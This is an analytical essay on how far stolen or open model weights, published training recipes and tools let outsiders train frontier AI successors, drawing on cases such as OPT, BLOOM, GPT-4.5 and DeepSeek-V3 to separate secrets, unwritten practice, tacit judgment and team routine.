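# Tacit knowledge in frontier AI training: whether open recipes and AI coding agents are lowering the barrier

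## What stolen weights contain and what training a successor needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Almost all of its ability is stored in its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that a long and expensive training run adjusts. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Building a better one takes more, including the practical knowledge of engineers who have carried out such runs before. Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and find it hard to write down. Some analysts have therefore argued that stealing weights is of limited use, because the stolen model becomes outdated and the thief cannot train its replacement.

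The frontier is the capability of the best models that exist at a given date, including unreleased ones. A successor is a new, more capable model that either the thief or the victim may train after the stolen one. The victim's successor is the one that makes the stolen model outdated.

### How a model is made

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence described the whole process for a family of six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest has about 379 billion weights, stored at two bytes each in a 758-gigabyte file.

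Training starts with pretraining, in which the model receives stretches of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and predicts each next token. A procedure called the optimizer then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the prediction error, known as the loss. For the largest K2 model, the team repeated this 450,000 times, using about 34 million tokens at each step and 15.1 trillion in all. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing.

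Midtraining continues the same training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text, in this case about 1.9 trillion tokens. The team also lengthened the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens over midtraining's four stages.

Post-training turns the result into a model that can carry out tasks, mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a sandbox or with a search engine, a program scores the outcome, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist models this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions. It then merged their weights into a single model and trained that model on worked demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps. Developers divide and name these stages differently, and *What Carries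 Forward?* (2026), a study of what they disclose about pretraining, allows for this in its criteria.

No single chip can hold a model of this size during training, so engineers spread it over many accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as GPUs. In the K2 case, each large matrix of weights was split across the eight GPUs of one server, while different groups of servers worked on different portions of the text. After every step, all the machines must pool their corrections before any can start the next. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), which proposes a looser arrangement, describes this global lockstep as the current norm. Lockstep makes training fragile. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) explains that a step goes no faster than its slowest participant, and that one stalled process can idle every healthy chip in the job. It cites runs on 12,288 GPUs and, for Meta's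 Llama 4 Behemoth, 32,000.

Smaller projects work the same way. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 32 billion weights took about 47 days for pretraining and midtraining and nine for post-training, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This figure covers applying a settled method and excludes any substantial research that would have changed the method.

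### What a weight file gives a thief

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights focused on weights because they embody the computing, data and improvements in method that went into training. An attacker would need all of these to reproduce the weights, but one who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into) and enough computing to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens at the time.

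A weights file reveals much of the model's architecture. Weights are stored in blocks called tensors, and a file in the common safetensors format begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, according to the documentation on docs.rs. Someone with the largest K2 model could use this header to count its 61 layers, find their width, and see that most layers hold 192 "experts", small sub-networks of which the model uses only a few for any given token. Other settings don't affect the tensors' shapes, including the number of experts used per token (eight, plus one that is always on) and the constant that governs how the model represents a word's position. Developers who release weights normally supply these settings in a small configuration file, but a thief who had only the tensors would have to guess and test them.

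In an online forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant suggested trying the standard options for a missing component and keeping whichever scored best. Another estimated that working out the architecture would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how much of the design was new. That is a guess, and the range is too wide to rely on. The same participant thought the scenario unrealistic, because a thief who could reach the weights could probably take important parts of the code as well. Not knowing the architecture looks like a weak obstacle, at least for a model built mostly from familiar parts.

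Once the model runs, the thief can adapt it by training it further on new examples, which takes far less computing than pretraining. The thief can also distill it, which means training another model on its outputs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a "student" model learning to replicate the knowledge and capabilities of a "teacher". Distillation requires only the teacher's outputs, so it can be done without stealing the weights. CyberScoop reported in September 2026 on an advisory in which three US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. With the weights, however, the thief can distill the model without the developer limiting the number of queries or closing the account. Distillation transfers abilities that the teacher already has, so it is more useful for catching up with the stolen model than for surpassing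 it.

### What the file leaves out

The K2 release gives some sense of how much training uses and produces besides the final weights. For the six models together, the team also published 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 intermediate checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. A thief who takes one weight file gets none of this, nor a working cluster or the people who keep it running.

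Some of the missing pieces matter much more to a thief than others. The optimizer state probably matters least. It consists of running averages that the optimizer keeps for each weight, and it is normally saved in a checkpoint, a copy of a run's state from which the run can resume. The K2 Team discarded it halfway through pretraining its largest model. The second phase started from the weights alone, with the size of the updates rising gradually over the first 1,000 steps, and then ran for another 239,000 steps. A thief could continue training a stolen model in the same way.

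Training data is harder to replace, though the weights do reveal something about it. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the proportions of different kinds of text in a model's fine-tuning data, using only its weights before and after fine-tuning. In tests on two small, old models fine-tuned on known mixtures, the average error for each category was as low as 4.6 percentage points on BERT and 10.4 on GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) used the weights to pick a substitute data set from a large collection of text, and models trained on the substitute sometimes came close to the original's performance.

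Neither result would help a thief much in training a successor. Both concern fine-tuning, where the data set is small and the starting point is known. Huang and colleagues also needed samples from the same source as the hidden data. Recovering the make-up of trillions of pretraining tokens from a single set of final weights is a much larger problem, and neither work attempts it.

The weights also lack a record of what the developers tried and rejected. The K2 Team first planned to use 67 million tokens per step, close to the figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained on a similar amount of text. It tested scaled-down versions of that batch size on three small models, comparing each with a batch about half as large at nine learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). The smaller batch lowered the final training loss by between 2.7 and 5.1 percent. On text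 held back for checking, the gain was smaller, and one of the three models did very slightly worse. The team then halved the planned batch size. The finished weights reflect that decision but don't record the comparison behind it, and anyone planning a larger successor would have to work out the batch size again.

The final model also doesn't show what went wrong during training. While pretraining the largest model, the team went back past the latest checkpoint to an earlier one 40 times, nearly always because the loss had suddenly jumped. *K2-Horizon* reports that 69 percent of the jumps in the first phase occurred during stretches of training that the team later discarded.

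### The four inputs to a successor

The inputs to AI are usually listed as computing, data and algorithms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) starts from this list and uses "algorithms" broadly, to cover both novel techniques and "design know-how". When asking what a thief can build, it helps to count those two separately, which makes four inputs.

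Training a successor requires accelerators and enough time on them for experiments as well as the final run. Published costs often leave out the experiments. For instance, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3 covered only the final run.

Data means the text for pretraining and midtraining, plus the tasks, environments and checking programs for reinforcement learning.

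A recipe is a written account of how a model was trained, covering its architecture, data mixture, settings, stages and order of work. Whether it is as short as a page or as long as a book, a thief can copy it in seconds.

Know-how is what a team must know, beyond what the weights contain, to carry out a training run. A recipe records part of it. A team with the chips, the data and the instructions discovers the rest when it tries to follow them. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts some of the problems that the developers of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, had on a cluster of 60 servers with new Nvidia chips. Some of the standard software did not yet support the hardware. Processing speed fell by more than a fifth when the job grew from 16 servers to 60, and the developers had to tune the system to recover it. One start-up took more than eight hours because processes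 were waiting on one another to read the data. None of these problems came from a shortage of chips or text, and no one could have predicted them from the general plan for training such a model.

The know-how barrier is the extra time, staff and computing that a team with enough chips and data needs because it lacks know-how. The definition assumes enough chips and data because a state that cannot buy accelerators may fail to train a frontier model for that reason alone, and its failure would not be evidence about know-how.

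Weights and know-how also differ in their value to a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the advantage from a stolen technique "generative" because a better training method improves every model its new owner builds, whereas a frontier weight file gives immediate use of one model. But they add that a stolen recipe has value only to someone with the computing, data and engineering talent to execute it. If they are right, a thief who stole both the weights and the recipe could still lack the resources to train a successor.

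Developers publish some of these inputs, to very different degrees. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its developer discloses nothing about how it was made. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code, settings, logs and intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues call this complete history the "model flow" and argue that all of it should be open. An open-weight release puts everyone in roughly the position of someone who has stolen the weights, so what outsiders then build is evidence of how useful the weights are without the rest.

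### The question in December 2026

If weights do not carry know-how, whether the lack of it still holds a thief back may depend on which model the thief is trying to build. A team could find last year's models easy to reproduce and still be as far as ever from this year's frontier.

Four developments may be lowering the barrier. Developers of open-weight models publish detailed technical reports on how they trained their models. Fully open projects such as *K2-Horizon* and *Olmo 3* also release their data, code and logs. Shared frameworks, including PyTorch, Megatron-Core, TorchTitan and DeepSpeed, which Wang builds on, give a new team working code for spreading a model over many chips. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write, run and test code over many steps with little supervision, may be able to do work that once required an experienced engineer.

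Two other trends may be raising the barrier. First, training clusters keep growing. *SPARe* (2026) addresses training on more than 100,000 GPUs, a scale at which few people have ever worked. Second, the data recipes behind most frontier models remain proprietary, as Huang and colleagues note, so outsiders cannot tell how far published recipes have fallen behind.

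## What counts as tacit knowledge in model training

Know-how includes both a confidential data mixture and an engineer's sense that a training run is about to fail. A newcomer would have to acquire these in different ways, so it helps to sort know-how into kinds before asking whether the barrier is falling. Four kinds seem enough: secrets, unwritten practice, tacit knowledge and organizational routine.

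The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that people know more than they can put into words, as when they recognize a face. The sociologist Harry Collins later studied physicists trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that no laboratory succeeded using written sources alone. He also distinguished knowledge that people could write down, but haven't or won't, from knowledge that is hard to put into writing.

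### Four kinds of know-how

A secret is something a developer has written down but keeps from outsiders, such as the data mixtures behind most frontier models. A single leak is enough to pass it to an outsider, and publication makes it available to everyone.

Unwritten practice is knowledge that an engineer could explain in a page or less but that nobody has yet written down. Before the open collaboration BigScience trained the 176-billion-weight model BLOOM in 2022, its experiments with a 104-billion-weight model kept failing within the first few thousand steps. According to *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, a chapter in a public handbook for training engineers, one cause was a default setting in the Megatron-LM software that controls how widely the initial random weights are spread. The default of 0.02 was far too large for a model of that width. BigScience needed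 a series of failed runs to find this out, but anyone can now learn it from the handbook in a minute.

Strictly speaking, tacit knowledge is judgment that people gain by doing the work and can only partly explain. Another chapter of the handbook, *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, describes engineers who develop an intuition for loss curves after studying many of them. It also warns that "understanding" here mostly means recognizing a pattern, because engineers often don't know what caused it. A newcomer has to acquire this judgment through practice or find a tool that makes it unnecessary.

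Organizational routine is knowledge that a team holds collectively. It includes who watches the run at night, who may stop it, and how the people designing the model settle trade-offs with the people running the machines. Hundreds of people worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a recorded discussion among the model's engineers, the machine-learning and systems groups began collaborating closely six to nine months before the run. A rival that hired one of these engineers would get only that person's part of the routine. To get the whole, it would have to hire most of the team or develop its own routine over several runs. Smaller projects depend less on such routines because a handful of engineers can keep track of everything themselves.

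Money, chips and data are separate from all four, although a shortage of one can look like a shortage of another. For example, BigScience had plenty of text for its 104-billion-weight model, but a lot of it was garbage, which the handbook suggests was one of the main obstacles. The collaboration lacked a good enough idea of how clean the text had to be.

Money can also substitute for know-how. When Meta trained OPT-175B, an early open model with 175 billion weights, the team stayed close to settings that others had published. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the team had no time to test many alternatives, and idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. A richer team could have run the tests and found good settings without any special insight. The extra computing would then count as part of the know-how barrier.

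### The bug in torch.sum

The best-known debugging story from a frontier run is hard to place in any one category. During the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI's engineers faced several faults with seemingly unrelated symptoms. Some were crashes that occurred only once every hundred or thousand steps, which made them easy to dismiss. All of the faults turned out to come from torch.sum, the PyTorch function that adds up a list of numbers. The fullest description is in *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), an anonymous summary of the same discussion. It attributes the problem to certain uncommon patterns in the data, which made the function access memory it should not have touched.

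When the engineers voted on the most likely cause, the correct answer received the fewest votes. According to Deciphr AI, someone then read the code and noticed that OpenAI's run was using a path through the function that most PyTorch users probably never reach. OpenAI mostly used custom code for such operations and fell back on PyTorch's own functions in corner cases. Changing one line fixed all the outstanding faults, though the engineers did not say how many there were.

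Before the discovery, nobody knew about the bug, so nobody could have leaked it, taught it or taken it to a new employer. Once it was fixed, any PyTorch user could benefit by installing the corrected version, without knowing that the bug had existed. The lasting know-how is mostly in the team's routines. The team had built monitoring to distinguish hardware faults from software faults, and it kept investigating rare crashes that it could have tolerated. The engineers' intuition, which is what people usually mean by tacit knowledge, was wrong in this case. One vote is weak evidence of how good that intuition is in general, but it is a reason not to assume that experienced people are always right about such things.

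A tool can sometimes replace the search. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault in a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs. Expert developers spent five days rerunning the job with different settings and made no progress. The cause was a timing error that corrupted a few rows of numbers when rare combinations of tokens appeared. At first it changed the loss by only about 0.00001, far too little to see on a curve.

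OpGuard takes a compact fingerprint of the numbers entering and leaving each main operation in the model. It then compares the suspect run with a reference run and reports the first place where the two differ by even one bit. ByteDance's engineers have used it to diagnose 20 faults in production, 11 of them long-standing, and Zhou and colleagues report that diagnosis now takes minutes instead of days. An engineer with this tool needs much less experience to know where to look. The method requires a reference run that carries out the same computation, and it can only find places where the computation went wrong. If a run is failing because its learning rate is too high, a reference run with the same settings should match it exactly, so OpGuard would have no difference to report.

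### What Meta's engineers wrote down

The public logbook for OPT-175B should have passed on a good deal of know-how if writing things down were enough. Meta AI released the 114-page logbook in 2022, partly to help newcomers to the field. The reference page *OPT-175B* dates the main run from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022.

One of the engineers, Susan Zhang, described the project in a talk later that year. According to *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), unofficial notes on the workshop, five engineers had about a thousand GPUs for three months. They spent the first month on roughly ten false starts, then began a full-scale attempt called run 11, which they abandoned for run 12. A bug in the code that split the model across chips wasted some of the early work. Any lessons the team drew from those runs about good settings would have been unreliable too.

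*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the changes made during the main run. The team repeatedly lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint when the loss began to climb out of control. Early on, they also lowered the limit on the size of each correction from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a simpler optimizer but switched back when progress stalled. A newer version of Megatron made the run faster and somewhat steadier.

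Zhang and colleagues even turned one judgment into a rule that someone outside the team could follow. Their model used FP16, a 16-bit number format in which very small values round to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor that it adjusted during the run. When the run was in trouble, that factor tended to collapse toward zero while the signals in the model's last layer grew. The team therefore restarted from points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's signals would shrink.

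The reasons for the changes are harder to recover. The course notes credit the team with recording the intent behind each experiment, but that intent is not evidence that a change worked for the reason given. In Teague's account of the talk, the team had no formal process for systematic experiments and made most decisions by debating them. It was changing one large run while it was underway, and could not afford a second run without each change for comparison. Resetting the scaling factor, for instance, only sometimes rescued the run. *OPT* does not explain why, and the engineers may not have known. Some of the missing reasons were probably discussed but never written down, and others were probably never known.

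It is also unclear how far the lessons apply to other training runs. The team's 66-billion-weight model was less stable than its 175-billion-weight model, and the best settings seemed to differ between two generations of Nvidia chips. Some of the advice is also out of date. In the talk, Zhang attributed the choice of FP16 to an oversight, as the team could have used bfloat16, a format that covers a much wider range of values and usually needs no scaling factor. BLOOM used bfloat16, and its loss jumped only once, recovering within 200 steps. BigScience had also cleaned its data and added a stabilizing layer, so the stability can't be attributed to the number format alone. Still, a team using bfloat16 has little need for the rule about scaling factors.

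### What to do when the loss jumps

An engineer's judgment matters most visibly when training loss suddenly jumps, which is called a loss spike. The K2 Team rolled back its largest model 40 times, nearly always in response to a spike. Engineers commonly respond to spikes in four ways, and each can be a mistake.

The easiest response to a loss spike is to wait. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* sorts spikes into those that recover quickly, those that recover slowly and those that never fully recover. In one 13-billion-weight experiment before BLOOM, the loss jumped many times, sometimes enormously, and always recovered quickly, so stopping the run each time would have wasted computing. But if the loss does not recover, every training step taken while waiting is wasted.

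Another response is to roll back to a checkpoint from before the spike. The open project LLM360 did this with an earlier model also named K2. The model card *K2 Spike 2* describes a first spike that began after the 160th checkpoint and lasted about 34 checkpoints. Restarting from the 160th removed that spike, but a second one began at the 186th, while the team was retraining the same stretch.

Engineers can also skip some of the data. While training PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, Google's researchers found that spikes seemed linked to particular batches of text, so they restarted from before the spike and left out a few batches. This makes sense if the text caused the spike, but that is hard to check. A single batch can be as long as a book, and according to the handbook, someone who reads the batch just before a spike will probably find nothing unusual, because the trouble often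 starts many steps earlier.

Lowering the learning rate worked for OPT, but an engineer who does it too readily slows learning for the rest of the run.

An experienced engineer chooses among these by looking at much more than the loss. The engineer checks whether the loss is returning to its earlier path or settling at a higher level, and looks at the size of the corrections and the strength of the signals inside the model, which may start growing before the loss does. If the training text comes from several sources, the engineer also checks whether the loss jumped on all of them. A faulty chip that silently produces wrong numbers can look the same on a chart, so the engineer has to consider that too. OpenAI's engineers compared the task to reading tea leaves and estimated that about half of the signs that worried them were harmless.

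The open project Marin shows how waiting out loss spikes can be a reasonable policy and still fail. While training a model with 32 billion weights, its engineers saw frequent spikes that went away on their own. *Marin 32B Spike Fixing* describes several precautions they tried anyway, including tighter limits on corrections and skipping steps with extreme values. None made much difference, though the engineers noticed that unusually large weight updates always came just before the spikes. Everything they had seen suggested that waiting was safe, until the loss spiked and did not return to its old level.

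### Whether "tacit" only means "not yet documented"

Knowledge described as tacit may often just be undocumented, and recent history gives this view considerable support. The initialization setting that delayed BigScience is now in a handbook, and *ML Engineering* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) lists public logbooks from half a dozen large training projects. *An Empirical Study of Issues in Large Language Model Training Systems* catalogs the symptoms, causes and fixes of 300 problems in three widely used software packages. In August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory taught model training in a course session of about an hour and a half. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) allotted about 30 minutes to starting a run and 60 to keeping it running.

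Even loss spikes are becoming better understood. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, traces them to the widely used Adam optimizer. Adam sets the size of its steps using a running record of earlier corrections, and under some conditions that record stops tracking the actual steepness of the loss. The notes *Research on Loss Spikes* summarize work by other researchers, who reproduced some of the instabilities of large models in small ones by raising the learning rate. If that works generally, a newcomer can practice on spikes without paying to train a large model. But Zhang found that many of the OPT team's problems were hard to reproduce at smaller scale.

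There is some weak evidence against the skeptic. In early 2024, a 70-billion-weight run failed at Ai2, the institute behind Olmo 3, even though the OPT and BLOOM records had been public for more than a year. Ai2's team later discussed the failure on Interconnects. The records may have left out something that can only be learned through practice, or Ai2 may have run into a new problem that no one, however experienced, would have foreseen.

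A better test would give two teams the same chips, data and documents, where only one team had done a large run before. If the newcomers wasted no more time or compute than the veterans, the missing knowledge would have been merely undocumented. If they did worse at first but caught up after a run or two, practice would have taught them something the documents did not. If experienced people did well only when they stayed together as a team, the advantage would be organizational.

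Researchers could run a cheaper version of this test using loss spikes. LLM360 published the checkpoints from its two spikes along with the corresponding normal ones, and other open projects have released full training logs. Researchers could show veterans and well-read beginners the data up to the start of each spike and ask which runs would recover. The veterans would have to beat both the beginners and a simple rule such as "always wait". If they could not, their intuition about spikes would not be knowledge of any kind, and newcomers would not be at a disadvantage without it.

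## What it means for the barrier to fall

Comparing newcomers and veterans on the same chips would measure the know-how barrier for one model at one date. Anyone repeating the comparison a year later would have to choose whether to ask both teams for the same model or for that year's best model, and the barrier could shrink by one measure while growing by the other.

### The fixed-level barrier and the frontier barrier

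Let K(c, t) be the know-how barrier to reaching capability c at date t. An analyst would have to convert staff time, computing and delay into one unit of effort, such as person-years. If N(c, t) is the total effort of a newcomer with enough chips and data, and V(c, t) that of a veteran team with the same resources, then

K(c, t) = N(c, t) − V(c, t).

The fixed-level barrier is K(c, t) with c held constant, for example at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The frontier barrier is K(F(t), t), where F(t) is the best capability at date t. F(t) rises whenever anyone trains a model better than all existing ones.

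This table uses invented numbers to show how the two can diverge. K, measured in person-years, halves every year at a fixed level and doubles from each level to the next. The frontier, in bold, rises by one level a year.

| Capability | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | **40** | 20 | 10 |
| Level 2 | 80 | **40** | 20 |
| Level 3 | 160 | 80 | **40** |

The barrier falls in every row, but the effort a newcomer needs to reach the frontier grows by 40 person-years each year. If the frontier rose by two levels a year instead, that effort would double annually.

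More generally,

dK(F(t), t)/dt = ∂K/∂t + (∂K/∂c) × (dF/dt).

Here ∂K/∂t is the change in the fixed-level barrier, which is negative if useful recipes and tools are spreading. The product is the amount the frontier's advance adds to the barrier. It is positive as long as more capable models take more know-how to build, which seems likely, though simpler methods sometimes produce better models.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, drew a similar distinction for the cost of computing. In their model, money buys operations, a training algorithm turns those operations into performance, and both conversions improve over time. One result is an "access effect", in which a given level of performance gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The other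 is a "performance effect", in which the same budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders keep discovering new capabilities first, even while older ones spread to everyone else.

Their model first assumes that all developers benefit equally from better methods. They then drop this assumption because leading companies keep many of their advances to themselves, which widens the gap between them and other developers. They also acknowledge that plenty of computing power does not guarantee a powerful model, because large training runs also need talented researchers. K is meant to isolate that part of the problem.

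One of their exceptions also applies to know-how. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders have had almost no room to improve since. For a task like that, F(t) stops rising and the frontier barrier becomes a fixed-level barrier, which followers can gradually overcome.

General-purpose models have shown no such ceiling, and each new one brings its own difficulties. Vlad Feinberg, a pretraining lead at Google DeepMind, explained in The Peterman Post's interview *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead* that the team can't rehearse at full size because each major run uses more computing than any before it. He compared this to practicing on two small image collections and then having to succeed on the first attempt with ImageNet, a far larger one. Methods that work at small scale often fail at large scale, so much of the research goes into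 rules for turning a computing budget into a training plan and predicting how good the resulting model will be.

Engineers who have seen such predictions fail on earlier large runs presumably know better which ones to distrust, which would add to K. But some problems are new to veterans too. OpenAI's engineers, for example, had to search for a long time to find the bug in torch.sum. Such problems raise both N and V, so a very expensive frontier run is not in itself evidence of a high know-how barrier.

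### How many people it would take to retrain GPT-4

The best-known evidence that the fixed-level barrier is falling comes from OpenAI's recorded discussion of GPT-4.5 in April 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the engineers what it would take to build GPT-4 again. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought it would probably take five to ten people. GPT-4 originally took "hundreds of people" and nearly all of OpenAI's effort, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, which relies on a Business Insider article. On those figures, the new team would be at most a twentieth of the size.

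However, the larger figure probably doesn't refer to GPT-4. Deciphr AI quotes almost the same words about GPT-4.5, and *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* also links the hundreds of people to GPT-4.5. If those summaries are right, the comparison is between two models at roughly the same date. GPT-4.5, the frontier model, took hundreds of people, while a model at GPT-4's level would have taken five to ten. That would be a good illustration of the difference between the frontier and a fixed level, but it would not show how much easier GPT-4 had become to build.

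The credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are a better starting point. They list 18 core contributors to pretraining and 24 people under "training run babysitting", and many names appear on both lists. Another 36 names are listed for pretraining data and ten for scaling up the computing cluster, again with some of the same people. The total becomes much larger only if it includes the people who worked on vision, alignment, evaluation and deployment. A team of five to ten would be roughly two to five times smaller than the group of 18 or the group of 24. That is a large change for two years, but much less than twentyfold.

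Paino's estimate seems to cover only the training run. Paino supported it by citing GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's caliber that OpenAI had trained using much of what came out of the GPT-4.5 research program. Windows Central quotes Paino as saying that "doing that run itself" took far fewer people. The finished product took many more: *GPT-4o System Card* (Hurst, Lerer and colleagues, 2024) lists core contributors alphabetically by first name, and the list passes 50 before it reaches the letter E. GPT-4o also handled speech and images, with separate leads for audio and visual perception, so some of those people did work that a plain copy of GPT-4 would not need.

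Feinberg's account of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, low-cost Google model, shows the same gap between the run and the model. Feinberg told The Peterman Post that "probably" five people kept the run going for 40 days, working in shifts between Paris and Mountain View and sleeping little. If the software that fed text to the model slowed down, or part of the data was missing or wrongly indexed, someone had to fix it quickly because the chips were sitting idle or doing useless work.

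A count of the people on the rotation leaves out a good deal of work done before those 40 days. The team wanted a mixture-of-experts design, like that of the largest K2 model, but spreading the experts over many chips would have made the model too slow for Google Search. The design looked practical only after an engineer on Feinberg's team, working with colleagues elsewhere in the company, proposed putting different layers on different chips instead, so that much of the communication could overlap with other computation.

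### What the small team would inherit

Both estimates are about insiders. They suggest that V, the effort a veteran team needs, is small for a model at an established level, but they give no figure for N. If OpenAI's private software made the work easier only for its own staff, V would fall, N would stay the same, and K would rise. The implications for a newcomer therefore depend on why the work got easier.

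Some of the improvement comes from just knowing that the thing can be done. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who took part in the discussion, called this "a huge cheat code", according to Windows Central. Feinberg's interview with The Peterman Post suggests why. Feinberg described a research project as a network of possible milestones, any of which may turn out to be unreachable. A researcher has to judge the odds of each path before spending months on it. News of a rival's success shows that at least one path leads to the goal, which makes it easier to justify carrying on after a failure. It doesn't show which path, though a good recipe might. Outsiders learn that the goal is reachable as soon as the developer announces the model, so this knowledge lowers N as well as V.

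Software and systems built for a larger model can make a smaller one easier to train. Deciphr AI attributes the easier retraining of GPT-4 to past experience and better systems, and notes that GPT-4.5 required new ways to manage the run's state and train across several clusters. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a commentary on the discussion, concludes that the resulting system could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people and greater stability. This makes sense, because software that can handle GPT-4.5 should handle a smaller training run more easily. A newcomer who has only the weights does not get this software or these systems.

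Such systems can take years to build. Feinberg's team has been through three or four generations of its distillation software, and one rewrite took about four months. Feinberg could not imagine getting the results of a later model, Flash 3.0, without that work.

A team may also reach an old level of capability more cheaply. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that the reasoning techniques developed around September 2024 cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer could match a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. A newcomer can therefore avoid some of the problems of a very large pretraining run, but it would need to know how to do reinforcement learning well.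 Epoch AI also cautions that the extra experiments may use up some of the savings. This is a reason to define K by capability rather than by the difficulty of repeating a particular run.

Nobody at OpenAI has said how much each of these contributed. The company could find out by asking ten of its engineers to retrain GPT-4 with only public software, and ten capable outsiders to do it with the internal code. For now, Paino's example suggests that the software and research inherited from GPT-4.5 mattered most, because GPT-4o relied so heavily on them, so five to ten is a poor guide to how many people a thief would need. The estimate was also offhand, though well informed, since Paino, Selsam and Amin Tootoonchian, the third engineer in the discussion, are all credited on GPT-4.

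### Catch-up time

Observing K directly requires running matched teams. Catch-up time, the delay between one developer first reaching a capability and another reproducing it, is much easier to observe. Published comparisons of open-weight and closed models usually report something like this delay, in months.

Know-how is only one of the things that affect catch-up time. In the model Pilz and colleagues describe, a developer with a smaller budget has to wait until computing gets cheap enough, even if it already knows exactly what to do. A long catch-up time can therefore reflect a shortage of chips. Distillation can shorten the time by letting a developer catch up without learning how its rival trained the model. Hiring shortens it too. According to Pilz and colleagues, by 2023 improvements in efficiency were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. A company that hires several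 of them is no longer much of a newcomer, so its speed is weak evidence of the barrier facing a team that can't hire such people.

The starting date is also uncertain. Outsiders usually count from a model's release, but its developer may have had the capability for months by then, which would make the catch-up time look too short. A rival may also not have tried to reproduce the result right away.

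Even if catch-up time were measured perfectly, it could stay constant while followers fell further behind in capability. A follower that trails by L months lacks the capability the frontier gained in those months, F(t) − F(t − L), where F(t) is frontier capability at time t. When progress speeds up, the same lag means a larger capability gap.

### Which measure matters for which worry

The fixed-level barrier is the relevant one for misuse. If a model above some level of capability could help a criminal group break into power companies, the risk depends on how hard it is for such a group to reach that level. The level does not become less dangerous just because OpenAI or Google has built stronger models. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first among the largest developers and then spread as costs fall. The frontier still has some bearing on misuse, because defenders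 could use stronger models to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where attackers may have a lasting advantage. If a stolen model already has the dangerous capability, the thief can use it without training anything, so K offers no protection.

Catch-up time matters most to whoever has to prepare defenses against dangerous AI capabilities. A government that learns a leading company has such a capability wants to know how many months remain before others have it too. The government cares little whether they get it through know-how, cheaper chips, distillation or hiring.

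In a race between states, the frontier barrier matters more. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small lead can bring disproportionate rewards in zero-sum competition, such as trading or litigation. Military rivalry is at least partly like this. A state that can now rebuild a two-year-old model with a dozen engineers has gained little on a rival that is two generations ahead.

A thief with stolen weights could face either barrier, depending on its aim. If it wants a successor only slightly better than the stolen model, the barrier is a fixed level a little above that model, and waiting may make the job easier. If it wants to keep up with the victim, its target is F(t), and waiting helps only if know-how reaches the thief faster than the amount needed at the frontier grows.

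## What technical reports disclose and what they leave out

Newcomers can most easily get know-how from the technical reports that developers of open-weight models publish, since anyone can download them. Closed laboratories disclose far less. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) published alongside the model's weights, is a good test of how much a newcomer can learn from such reports.

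### What the DeepSeek-V3 report teaches

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. In nearly every layer, a small component called the router scores each token against 256 experts and sends it to the best eight. One more expert handles every token. Each token therefore passes through only about 37 billion weights, or 5.5 percent of the total. The computing needed for a token depends on that smaller number, so the model can store more without a proportional increase in the computing needed to train it.

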